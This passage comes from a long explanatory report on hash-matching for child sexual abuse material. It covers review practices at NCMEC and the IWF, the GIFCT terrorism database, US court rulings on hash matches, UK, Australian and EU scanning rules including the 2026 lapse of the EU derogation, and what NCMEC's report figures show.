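NCMEC requires three reviews, but the number varies between organisations. Rottier and her colleagues also interviewed staff at five organisations that keep hash lists, including Interpol, the IWF and the Canadian Centre, and reported their procedures anonymously. Two of the five always require three reviews. Another cut the number from three to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. With fewer reviews, staff see less abuse and can process more files. But a third opinion can still expose doubtful cases. In the half of the Dutch experiment where reviewers could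 see earlier votes, at least one of the three disagreed about roughly 8% of the files.

The Dutch experts most often disagreed because only one of them recognised a picture as part of a known series. Dutch courts allow police to classify a whole series as CSAM if at least one item in it shows explicit abuse, even if other pictures in it would look harmless alone. An auditor who saw only one of those pictures might think a correct entry was a mistake. The next most common reason for disagreement was difficulty estimating age.

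Outside formal audits, people find wrong entries mainly when those entries match an uploaded file. A reviewer at the provider can see that the file is innocent, and the provider can then tell the organisation that runs the list. This works only if the provider reviews its matches, and it can't catch wrong entries that never match anything. The IWF also has a quality-assurance team that reviews its assessors' decisions.

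The public can notice mistakes on lists of web addresses more easily than mistakes on hash lists. In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia article because of an album cover it reproduced. British users soon ran into the block, and the IWF reversed its decision within days. When a hash is wrongly listed, one person's upload fails or account closes, and that person may never learn which file was responsible.

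### One picture, different laws

Whether an entry is an error can depend on the country, and the five cartoons that NCMEC removed might have been valid entries in Britain. The IWF's list includes 8,988 drawings, computer-generated pictures and similar items that are illegal there but, according to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, not in many other countries.

Interpol tries to avoid this problem with a narrow category called the baseline. An image qualifies only if it shows a real child who appears to be under 13 and meets strict criteria for sexual content. According to the IWF, such material is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. ICMEC's survey doesn't support so strong a claim, because it found 10 countries with no specific law on CSAM, although more general laws may apply there.

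The baseline makes international agreement easier by excluding images of most teenagers, although these are also illegal in many countries. The smallest of the five lists in the Dutch researchers' study is limited to severe material showing real children under 13 and has fewer than 500,000 entries. The largest covers a wider range of material and has more than 10 million. The IWF grades its entries against the laws of five countries as well as the baseline, so companies that use different definitions can use the same list.

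### Could other content be added?

Matching software works the same way whatever its hashes represent. Critics worry that a government could have the hash of a protest video or a leaked document added to a list, and that users would have no way of finding out.

Something similar happened with website blocking. In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched Cleanfeed, a system to block web addresses on the IWF's list. Critics warned that it could be put to other uses. In 2011 film studios won a court order that made BT use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The IWF's list still covered only child sexual abuse, because the court order named Newzbin2 separately. Strict rules for a list therefore do not limit what else a company can be made to block once it has the technology.

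The organisations that run the lists point to several safeguards. NCMEC cites its three reviews and the outside audit. The IWF says it verifies every hash it contributes and is "independent of government and police". Companies choose whether to use either list, and many have people check the matches.

Repeated reviews catch individual mistakes, but they would not stop an organisation that decided to widen its own rules. The organisations are also not fully independent of government, since the Home Office has funded the IWF team that assesses images, and the US Justice Department supports NCMEC's CyberTipline. Neither fact shows that a government has influenced an entry. Human review of matches is probably the best protection against a secret addition, because a moderator who opened the file would see that it showed, for example, a protest rather than child abuse. Human review would not help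 if the company blocked matches automatically, or if the government could order the company to cooperate and keep quiet.

### The terrorism database

Hash sharing has already spread openly to terrorist content, through a separate database that several large technology companies created in 2016. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that the industry founded in 2017, now runs the database.

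At first the companies accepted only material from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. According to GIFCT (2021), this was the standard they could agree on, and in practice nearly all the hashes related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups. This rule excluded manifestos by white supremacist attackers, although experts widely recognised these as terrorist propaganda.

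GIFCT then widened the rules. In 2019 it began to accept footage that attackers had recorded or broadcast themselves, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. Under the rules in GIFCT (2022), a hash must meet at least one of three conditions:

- it relates to an entity on the UN list
- it comes from content that a perpetrator or accomplice made, in an attack that triggered GIFCT's incident response
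- it fits one of GIFCT's categories of terrorist or violent extremist behaviour

By the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, or more than five hashes per item, according to GIFCT (2025). About 91% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour, and about 76% of those were labelled as glorifying terrorist acts. Deciding what counts as glorification takes more judgement than checking whether a group is on a UN list.

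This history supports only part of the critics' argument. The companies did not secretly add terrorist videos to a child-abuse list, and GIFCT published its rules. But the history does show that a list can expand a long way without anyone acting in bad faith. Within a few years, the scope grew from an outside body's list to criteria that GIFCT wrote itself, and there was a reasonable case for each step. For example, it was hard to defend listing Islamist manifestos while leaving out white supremacist ones.

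The checks on entries are also weaker than NCMEC's. Member companies add hashes directly, and GIFCT neither owns nor stores the original files. Other members can say whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it positive. A company may delete the original when its retention period ends, and then it can't recheck its entry. Some companies remove the hash at that point. In 2024 a working group led by terrorism researchers recommended changes to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to introduce them during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

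Only members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Each member decides under its own policies what to do about a match, so adding a hash does not automatically remove the file. Letting members decide makes it easier for companies with different rules to share one list, but the same video may be removed from one service and stay on another.

GIFCT's membership has also spread beyond social media. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) names seven new members, including GitHub, which hosts software code, and Anthropic, which develops AI models. GIFCT shares hashes between companies, but its rules cover terrorist and violent extremist content and make no provision for model weights.

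## What the law requires and what it leaves voluntary

American companies may choose whether to check users' files against a hash list, while regulators in Britain and Australia now expect certain services to scan. In the European Union, a company needs special permission to scan private messages, and for almost four months in 2026 none was in force.

### The American duty to report

The main American rule, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The same section states that providers do not have to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. The duty depends on what a company knows, so a company that never looks may have little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC to file reports, but most of them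 filed none in 2025. These figures can't distinguish a company that has no CSAM from one that doesn't search for it.

Congress strengthened the duty in May 2024 with the REPORT Act. Companies must now also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with a child to commit a sexual offence. The Act raised the maximum fine for a first deliberate failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest providers and to $600,000 for others. It also made companies keep the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to ask for them.

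In 2025, the first full year under the new rules, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% and reports of online enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes much of this to the Act, and says the trafficking figures are now more realistic because companies had under-reported the crime. Congress therefore increased reporting without requiring companies to search, but the reports cover only what companies already knew about or had chosen to look for.

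### Why Congress doesn't order companies to scan

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's private files. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons, but it does apply to a company that acts as an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

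If Congress required every email provider to scan its users' attachments, courts would probably treat the scans as government searches of millions of people not suspected of a crime. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence, so the law might make offenders harder to convict.

Supporters of compulsory scanning could reply that the Court in *Skinner* went on to uphold the railway tests, allowing them without individual suspicion because their purpose was to prevent accidents. CSAM scanning also has a purpose other than prosecution, since it stops images from spreading. But this reply is weak as long as a match leads directly to a police report, because in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) the Court rejected a hospital programme that tested pregnant patients for drugs without their consent and passed positive results to police.

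Congress has considered ways to pressure companies without ordering them to scan. The STOP CSAM bill would let victims sue providers for certain intentional, knowing or reckless conduct involving the material, and would require large providers to publish annual reports on child safety. In June 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate. Under such a law, a company might start scanning to protect itself from lawsuits. Criminal defendants could then argue that the threat of liability had made the company an agent of the government.

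### When police may open a matched file

Even when a company scans voluntarily, the police officer who receives its report is bound by the Fourth Amendment. The officer may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but needs one to go beyond it. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which courier staff opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look inside without a warrant because the staff had already seen what was there.

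Hash matching makes this rule hard to apply. The software matches the hash of an uploaded file to one on a list, often without any employee opening the file. Somebody at the company may have viewed another copy years earlier, when its hash was added to the list, but courts disagree about whether that counts.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) began when AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, because federal law gave it special powers and duties. It also held that the analyst had gone further than AOL by opening the email and the three unmatched images. The court did not decide whether the analyst could have opened the matched image alone.

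Two other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft had used PhotoDNA to flag files in online storage, and the Fifth Circuit held that a detective who opened them had only confirmed what the match already indicated. The Sixth Circuit ruled similarly in *United States v. Miller* (2020), after Google matched two email attachments that none of its staff opened. The judges reasoned that the match made it virtually certain the files were the same as images Google employees had viewed before. Miller had not challenged the reliability of Google's system.

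The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had matched four attachments and reported them with only a general label for their content. A federal agent then opened them and learned exactly what the images showed, which was more than Google had told the government. The court also rejected the idea that viewing someone else's copy amounted to viewing Wilson's. It overturned his federal conviction, although a California appeals court had upheld the same search in a separate state case against him. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that police needed a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the officers had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

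A more accurate hash would help the police under *Miller* but do little for them under *Wilson*. The reasoning in *Miller* depends on how strongly a match shows that two files are the same, and a cryptographic match is stronger evidence of that than a perceptual one. Under *Wilson*, even a perfect match doesn't allow an officer to see more than the company's staff saw.

This affects how companies and police work, but it doesn't stop most investigations. An employee can open the file before the company reports it, though this exposes more staff to abuse imagery. Or the police can use the match to apply for a warrant, which takes them time. When a company reports thousands of automatic matches, either option can mean a lot of work.

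### Britain and Australia require more

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom sets out recommended measures in codes of practice. Since March 2025 these codes have called for perceptual hash matching against CSAM on three groups of services:

- large services, with more than seven million monthly UK users, that have a medium or high risk of CSAM images
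- other services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk
- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size

A company can use other measures if it can show that they meet its legal duties, but following the code is the safest way to comply. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It has already investigated file hosts. Including small file hosts is important because a service with few users can still store many files.

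The British codes leave out private messages, because the Act doesn't let Ofcom recommend this kind of scanning for them. Ofcom has a separate power to order a particular service to use approved technology, including on private communications.

Australia's rules cover messaging more directly. Two industry standards from the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took effect in December 2024. One covers services such as email and messaging, and the other covers a broad group of services that includes online storage. The standards require certain services to detect and remove known CSAM, for which hash matching is the obvious tool. A company does not have to do anything technically infeasible or build a systematic weakness into its encryption, but if it relies on either exception, it must take other suitable action. The maximum penalty for breaking a standard is A$49.5 million.

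The Australian standard for storage also covers some platforms that distribute AI models, so a regulator can already use it to oversee some model repositories. Scanning a public repository would raise fewer privacy objections than scanning messages, because anyone can download the files.

### How the European permission lapsed

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It did not cover messaging apps or web-based email until 21 December 2020, when a new definition brought them under it. Before then, companies that scanned these services only had to follow general data protection law. After that date, scanning that companies had done for years required either a national law allowing it or an exemption at EU level.

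In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed companies, but did not require them, to scan messages for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming (an adult approaching a child in order to abuse them). The EU later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further extension, to April 2028, because governments and the European Parliament still hadn't agreed on a permanent law.

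The European Parliament wanted a narrower exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. Its position would let companies scan for known material without a prior report, but they could look for new material or grooming only after a user, a trusted organisation or an authority had made a concrete report. They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages at all. Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* reports that Birgit Sippel, the member in charge of the proposal, argued that a narrower law would "withstand judicial scrutiny".

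The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, supported the Commission's version unchanged. Its talks with Parliament failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later, Parliament rejected the extension and let the permission to scan for known material expire, although it had endorsed such scanning 15 days earlier.

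| Date in 2026 | What Parliament voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | A shorter, narrower extension | 458 | 103 | 63 | Adopted as its position for talks |
| 26 March | The Commission's proposed extension | 228 | 311 | 92 | Rejected |
| 9 July | Rejecting the Council's new text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, because it needed 360 votes |
| 9 July | Rejecting the text after amendments | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed |

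The March result comes from *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) and the July results from *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), both by the European Parliament. Some accounts give different totals. For example, Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms, gives the 26 March totals for the July vote.

The July votes took place because the Council sent the proposal back for a second reading. At that stage, a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members rejects or amends it, so absences help it pass. More members voted to reject the text than to keep it, but they fell 46 votes short of the 360 needed.

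EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), an account by a network of digital rights groups that opposed the law, reports that 112 members did not take part in the vote to reject it. It also reports that 346 members voted to exclude scanning for grooming and 345 to exclude scanning for new CSAM. Both amendments had more support than opposition but fell 14 and 15 votes short of the required absolute majority. EDRi blames the timing, just before the summer break, and an urgent procedure that bypassed the responsible committee. This is fair evidence that Parliament was reluctant, but a second reading normally requires an absolute majority for such votes.

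Members managed to exclude encrypted messages. Bicer (2026) reported that the Council accepted this amendment because it wanted to act quickly. The Council gave final approval on 23 July, and the new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, has applied since 31 July.

### What companies must do to use it

*Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attaches conditions to the permission to scan. Before using a technology, a company must assess its effect on privacy and consult the data protection authority, though companies that were already scanning have a few months to do this. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, tell users about the scanning, give them a way to complain, and publish error rates every year. They must delete the data on a suspected case within 12 months.

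A person at the company must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but this doesn't apply to material already identified as CSAM. A company can therefore report a hash match that no employee has looked at, which is the situation that divided the American courts.

The regulation excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Client-side scanning checks a file before the device encrypts it, so without the words "will be", a company might have argued that the exclusion did not yet apply.

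### What happened to reports during the two gaps

The first gap began in December 2020, when the directive started to cover messaging, and lasted until the temporary exemption took effect the following summer. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. During the gap, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The IWF says this drop took 18 weeks.

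Campaigners and officials often cite the figure as evidence of what happens without legal permission. It mostly reflects one company's decision, since Facebook filed more than 90% of all CyberTipline reports worldwide in 2020. The fall shows how many reports depended on Facebook's scanning, but not how many police investigations or rescues failed to happen.

Police expected similar damage from the second gap. On the day Parliament rejected the extension, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Germany's federal police force, the BKA, warned of a drastic fall in reports.

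This time the largest companies kept scanning. A day after the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue, Agence Europe reported in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They also accused the EU of "irresponsible failure" for leaving them without legal certainty.

The best available evidence on what followed the lapse comes from Germany. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the BKA still received more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. The monthly numbers had fallen slightly, but the BKA said they often varied and it could not establish a link with the lapse.

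German reports might have fallen even without the lapse. Thomas Goger, a senior Bavarian prosecutor, said in an interview reported in Zeilmann's *Weniger Kinderpornografie* that reports from NCMEC already appeared to be declining in 2025. His office had opened 7,389 cases involving CSAM by mid-December, compared with 8,728 in all of 2024. He suspected that more services were using end-to-end encryption, which would prevent them from seeing the material.

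In July the BKA's president, Holger Münch, nevertheless said in the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* that the lapse had created a gap in detection. This is compatible with the BKA's earlier answer if he meant a gap in the law or the loss of reports from smaller companies. But his statement includes no figures for the months after April, so it is weaker evidence than the monthly counts.

The article on netzpolitik.org concludes that the EU doesn't need a law permitting voluntary scanning. The German figures don't support so broad a claim, because they cover one country and only a few months. They also include reports about public posts and stored files, which the lapse did not affect, so a steady total could hide a fall in reports about messages. Monthly figures for each company, separated by type of service, would largely settle whether reports about messages fell.

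The companies' legal position was also doubtful. They relied on other grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The preamble to the new regulation from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU notes that, without a national law or an exemption, general data protection law had not been enough to permit scanning since December 2020. The preamble doesn't address every argument the companies made, but a company that kept scanning took a legal risk, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. In November, a Commission official told national governments that legal uncertainty still kept some providers from searching on a large scale, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the privacy group anoni.net.

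The two gaps had different results mainly because the largest companies behaved differently in each. In 2025, five companies filed more than 75% of the reports to NCMEC. When scanning is voluntary, the legal departments of a few companies can decide whether reports from a whole continent keep reaching police.

Only slightly more than half of the reports the BKA received concerned possible crimes under German law. Critics call the rest false reports, but not all of them were necessarily hash-matching errors. American companies report under US definitions, and some reports come from classifiers or concern text rather than images. The result is similar for the people affected, because police still receive information about something private that was not a crime.

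### The unfinished permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, which critics soon called "Chat Control". Its most disputed part, the detection order, would have let a court or independent authority require a service to scan for known CSAM, new CSAM or grooming if the service had not done enough to reduce the risk of abuse. These orders could have applied to encrypted services too.

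Parliament's position on the proposal, adopted in November 2023, excluded encrypted messages and allowed detection orders only as a last resort, with a judge's approval and a time limit. Governments could not agree on compulsory scanning. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping detection orders and making voluntary scanning permanent, Mondaq reports. The Council adopted its position the next month.

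Parliament and the Council then disagreed in the trilogues, their negotiations with the Commission. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Council wants to let companies scan all users voluntarily. Parliament, despite its reputation for opposing scanning, wants to make companies scan, but only for known material, and only particular suspects with a judge's approval.

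Parliament's version would fit traditional ideas about police searches, but it would change what hash matching is for. The system now checks every upload, so it finds people whom nobody suspected. A search limited to suspects can only provide more evidence about people the police have already noticed, and it can't stop anyone else from uploading a listed file again. Hannah Swirsky of the IWF told TechRadar's *Chat Control* that limiting detection to suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

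More than 600 scientists sided with Parliament in an open letter in December 2026. They argue that tools for finding known CSAM are easier to evade and more likely to flag innocent people than their makers claim, and that tools for finding new CSAM and grooming make mistakes in at least a few per cent of cases. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results support the scientists' concern about false matches, though human review can keep many of these from reaching the police.

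A trilogue on 29 September ended without a deal on scanning, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* by Breyer (2026), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. According to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to look for known material, new material and grooming. France and Hungary refused to give up the detection of grooming. France also described the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession that governments had already made to Parliament.

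That concession may not be final. A leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scanning rules, according to another netzpolitik.org article, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Lawyers quoted there warn that this could allow client-side scanning. The proposal might also combine voluntary scanning of all users with detection orders. Critics say this gives Parliament none of the limits it asked for.

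Negotiators have scheduled another trilogue for 8 December 2026 and hope to finish there. If they fail, the temporary permission will remain in force until 3 April 2028. After that, companies would again have to choose whether to stop scanning messages or continue on legal grounds that a court might reject.

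## What the system achieves on large platforms

NCMEC received 21.3 million CyberTipline reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of these reports and companies sent the rest. The totals measure how much they found and reported. NCMEC's statistics page, *Data Insights*, warns against treating such figures as measures of how common a crime is, how many children suffer abuse, how many abuse images exist online or how many cases police open.

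| NCMEC figure for 2025 | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3 million reports | How often companies and the public sent something to NCMEC | How many offenders or children the reports concern, since hundreds can be about one person |
| 61.8 million files | The amount of material attached: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million other files | How many files companies missed |
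| 48% of images and 28% of videos were unique | Most of the reported videos, and about half of the images, were repeats | Whether a unique file was new or an old one that turned up only once |
| Just over 300 of more than 2,000 registered companies filed reports | Most registered companies reported nothing | Whether the others have no CSAM or don't look for it |
| Five companies filed more than 75% of company reports | The total depends on a few companies' detection programmes | Which services have the most CSAM |
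| 172,000 removal notices, with an average takedown time of 2.6 days | How quickly companies act when NCMEC contacts them | How long the material was online before anyone found it |

Meta filed nearly 11 million reports, about half of the total, and TikTok filed more than 3.6 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Two years earlier, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together filed about 85% of company reports, while Apple filed 267. In the Stanford Internet Observatory study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) warn that a high count may mean only that a company searches harder.

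Counts also change when companies package their reports differently. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Judiciary Committee, Meta (2026) said it had begun grouping copies of a viral image or meme into a single report. This contributed to the fall in reports in 2024, but it did not mean that people were sharing fewer files. Counts rose temporarily in mid-2025, when Meta expanded its scanning on Instagram and sent NCMEC many duplicate or near-duplicate reports.

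The average takedown time of 2.6 days measures a slower process than matching at upload, because NCMEC sends a removal notice only after someone has found the material online. Its staff keep sending notices until the company deals with the case. The notices also cover some legal but exploitative pictures of known victims, and text about them. A few companies could still be very slow despite this average. NCMEC separately lists notices that did not lead to removal.

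### What a high number of repeats means

About 34.5 million of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies reported in 2025 were repeats. On average, each distinct image appeared about twice and each distinct video between three and four times.

Every repeat that matching software reports is a small success, because the software recognised the file and the company could remove it. But it also means that somebody still had a copy and tried to store or share it. The number of repeats a company reports depends roughly on three things:

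repeats reported = attempted uploads of listed files × share of uploads checked × share of listed files recognised

Two companies could each report a million repeats in a year but miss very different numbers. If a company checks every upload and recognises 80% of listed files, people made 1.25 million attempts and 250,000 got through. If it checks only a fifth of uploads and recognises half of the listed files among them, people made 10 million attempts and nine million got through.

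In an extreme case reported by NCMEC, images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times, an average of about 190 times a day. The system has repeatedly recognised these images, but they still circulate. NCMEC does not publish yearly figures for this child, so outsiders can't tell whether the images are becoming rarer.

### How much do platforms stop?

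The large companies' recent figures don't include the share of listed files they catch. Meta has used PhotoDNA and similar tools since 2011 and keeps one of the industry's largest hash databases, according to Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026). In the last three months of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads filed more than 2.6 million reports, of which more than 2 million concerned photos and videos containing CSAM that users had shared or re-shared. Without an estimate of what Meta missed, readers can't tell whether these reports cover nearly all the listed files on its services or a small part of them.

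Other companies' figures also don't show how much material they missed. According to the Tech Coalition, Snap removed about 1.6 million pieces of content in 2023 and filed 690,000 reports. These totals include material that users flagged, so they don't show how much the matching software found either. Amazon reported 26,500 cases of confirmed CSAM in 2025 across the company and its subsidiaries.

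The best-known evidence that matching can have a large effect comes from Facebook. Meta's *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2021) reports that more than 90% of the content the company sent to NCMEC in October and November 2020 was the same as or visually similar to content it had reported before, and that copies of six videos made up more than half. If sharing is this concentrated, a company can remove a large part of the material it receives by recognising a small number of files.

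The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group, called Meta's presentation of these figures "wildly deceptive", citing the company's reliance on automated detection. The objection is reasonable, because a company that relies on hash matching will mostly report repeats, whatever else its users share. The 90% figure describes what Facebook caught, and repeats could have been a much smaller share of everything on the site. The six videos are still strong evidence that a few files can account for a very large number of uploads.

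Many people who shared these files may not have been seeking abuse imagery. According to Meta's *Help protect children campaign*, more than 75% of the people Meta reported showed no apparent intention to cause harm, and many were trying to raise the alarm or warn their families. The percentage is uncertain because Meta inferred intent from users' behaviour. If it is roughly right, blocking a viral video mostly stops ordinary people from passing it on. That still protects the child in the video and spares other users from seeing it, but it is different from disrupting a network of offenders.

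Matching also can't show how well a company handles new material. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 advertisements that had passed Meta's checks, most of which used pictures newly altered with AI.

There seems to be no independent measure of the prevalence of known CSAM on a large platform, which would remove much of the uncertainty. The number of reports is a poor substitute. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) questions whether it is a useful proxy for harm, partly because it combines very different kinds of behaviour. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) attributes a decade of growth in reports mainly to growth in the number of social media users. If that is right, reports could have multiplied without individual users becoming any more likely to share CSAM.

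Measuring prevalence would require comparing a random sample of files that had passed a company's checks with a full hash list. Only the company could provide the sample, and only an organisation that may lawfully handle CSAM could confirm the matches. A simpler test would be to add the hashes of harmless pictures to the list, upload copies of the pictures and count how many the company caught. This would measure how well the system recognises listed files without exposing anyone to abuse imagery, but it would not show how much CSAM people upload.

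### What police get from the reports

The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. They cite two estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest, 5% from testimony to Congress and 7.6% from a police officer. Both estimates cover only reports sent to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, the 61 regional units that handle most local investigations, so they exclude reports sent to federal agencies or other countries. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned uploads outside the United States.

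These percentages can't be converted directly into a number of arrests, because a single arrest can account for dozens of reports about the same suspect. The estimates also don't separate hash matches from other reports. The same problem affects the study's most direct evidence about children, a task force officer's estimate that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to a child being rescued or to officers contacting a child who was being sextorted (blackmailed with sexual images). Sextortion reports often come from conversations or from victims themselves, so hash matching may have had little to do with some of these cases.

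Even so, 3.8% is substantial for a system that produces so many reports. At that rate, 380 of every 10,000 reports would lead police to a child in need of help. One officer's estimate for one state is too little evidence to apply to the whole country, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that police get almost nothing useful from the reports.

Snap says its reports led to more than 1,000 arrests in 2023, or at least one for every 690 reports. The true number may be higher, because the law doesn't require American police to tell NCMEC what happened to a report. An older study, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, suggests a smaller role for platforms. It looked at 366 federal cases from 2013 to 2019 in which suspects had used Facebook to exploit children, and found that only 9% began with a report from Facebook or NCMEC. But the group drew its cases from Justice Department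 press releases, which leave out state prosecutions and may favour unusual or serious federal cases.

Grossman and colleagues found that the main difficulty is deciding which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a person uploading one listed image, but police may discover that only one of the uploaders is abusing a child. Nothing in the reports would have shown the difference. A better hash function wouldn't help, because both matches are correct. Police need information about the uploader, such as their access to children or earlier reports about them.

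Companies often leave useful information out of their reports. According to Grassley (2026), a letter quoting NCMEC, no law specifies what a CyberTipline report must contain. In 2025, more than 10% of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC and police are also reluctant to give companies detailed instructions, because they fear this would turn the companies into government agents.

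NCMEC classifies a report as a referral if it contains enough information for police to act, and as informational if it doesn't or if the image is viral and has been reported many times. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the total number of reports, perhaps because NCMEC can send one report to several countries. It also marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

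Police still receive more reports than they can use. Arab48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026) describes evidence that officers gave in February 2026 in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent with the state's task force, testified that many of Meta's reports were not useful. An anonymous officer said that reports to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that thousands each month often lacked the images or text needed for an investigation. NCMEC has no power to drop such reports before passing them on.

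Much of this recent growth came from reports about conversations rather than matched files. Meta says that reports of online enticement surged after the REPORT Act, and that NCMEC then sent many lower-priority ones directly to the task forces because of a coding error. Correcting the error cut non-CSAM reports to the task forces by about 45%. Meta wrote this account in reply to criticism from NCMEC, but it shows why hash matching isn't to blame for all the complaints about useless reports.

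### Protection or paperwork?

Supporters of the system can point first to benefits that don't depend on the police. Hash matching produces the vast majority of CSAM identifications and reports, according to the Tech Coalition, and 89% of the group's members used at least one image-matching tool in 2023. When a company removes a file, other users won't come across it by accident, and strangers have one less chance to view a child's abuse. In a survey that Snap attributes to NCMEC, 67% of survivors said that the distribution of their images affects them differently from the abuse itself, because it never ends. The system also seems to help some children directly, since a small share of reports do lead police to an abuser.

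Counting blocked copies may exaggerate the benefit, because one determined user can try several services, be blocked by most of them and still share the file. Nobody has published a comparison that settles how often this happens. But these retries can't cancel out the whole benefit if most people who share viral files are as casual as Meta's figures suggest. Someone who passes on a video in outrage is unlikely to search for another service when the first one blocks it. Displacement to other services is a more serious problem with committed offenders.

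The opposing view is that the system has become much better at producing reports than at protecting children. Around 95% of the reports that reach American task forces may lead to no arrest. NCMEC considered only 49% of the reports it received in 2022 actionable. Police could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, while TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. Every useless report takes time that an investigator could spend looking for a child. On this view, companies can point to millions of reports as proof of their commitment while leaving the expensive work to the police.

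A low arrest rate doesn't show that the other reports were worthless. A US federal department employee told the Stanford researchers that the CyberTipline is "like a 911 system" (the US emergency number) and that not every call has to end in a prosecution. The arrest rate also depends on how many investigators there are. A charity employee pointed out that a platform can detect and report a file in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months. Hiring more officers or choosing cases better could raise the rate without any change to the technology.

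Some of the reporting problems also seem fixable. In April 2026 Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together filed 81% of the previous year's reports. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had taken substantive steps to improve, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. For example, X.AI had resubmitted old reports with details of the user and their location, and Discord had reduced its reports of irrelevant content. Grassley led the inquiry, so his announcement naturally emphasises his success, but NCMEC had sharply criticised the same companies five months earlier.

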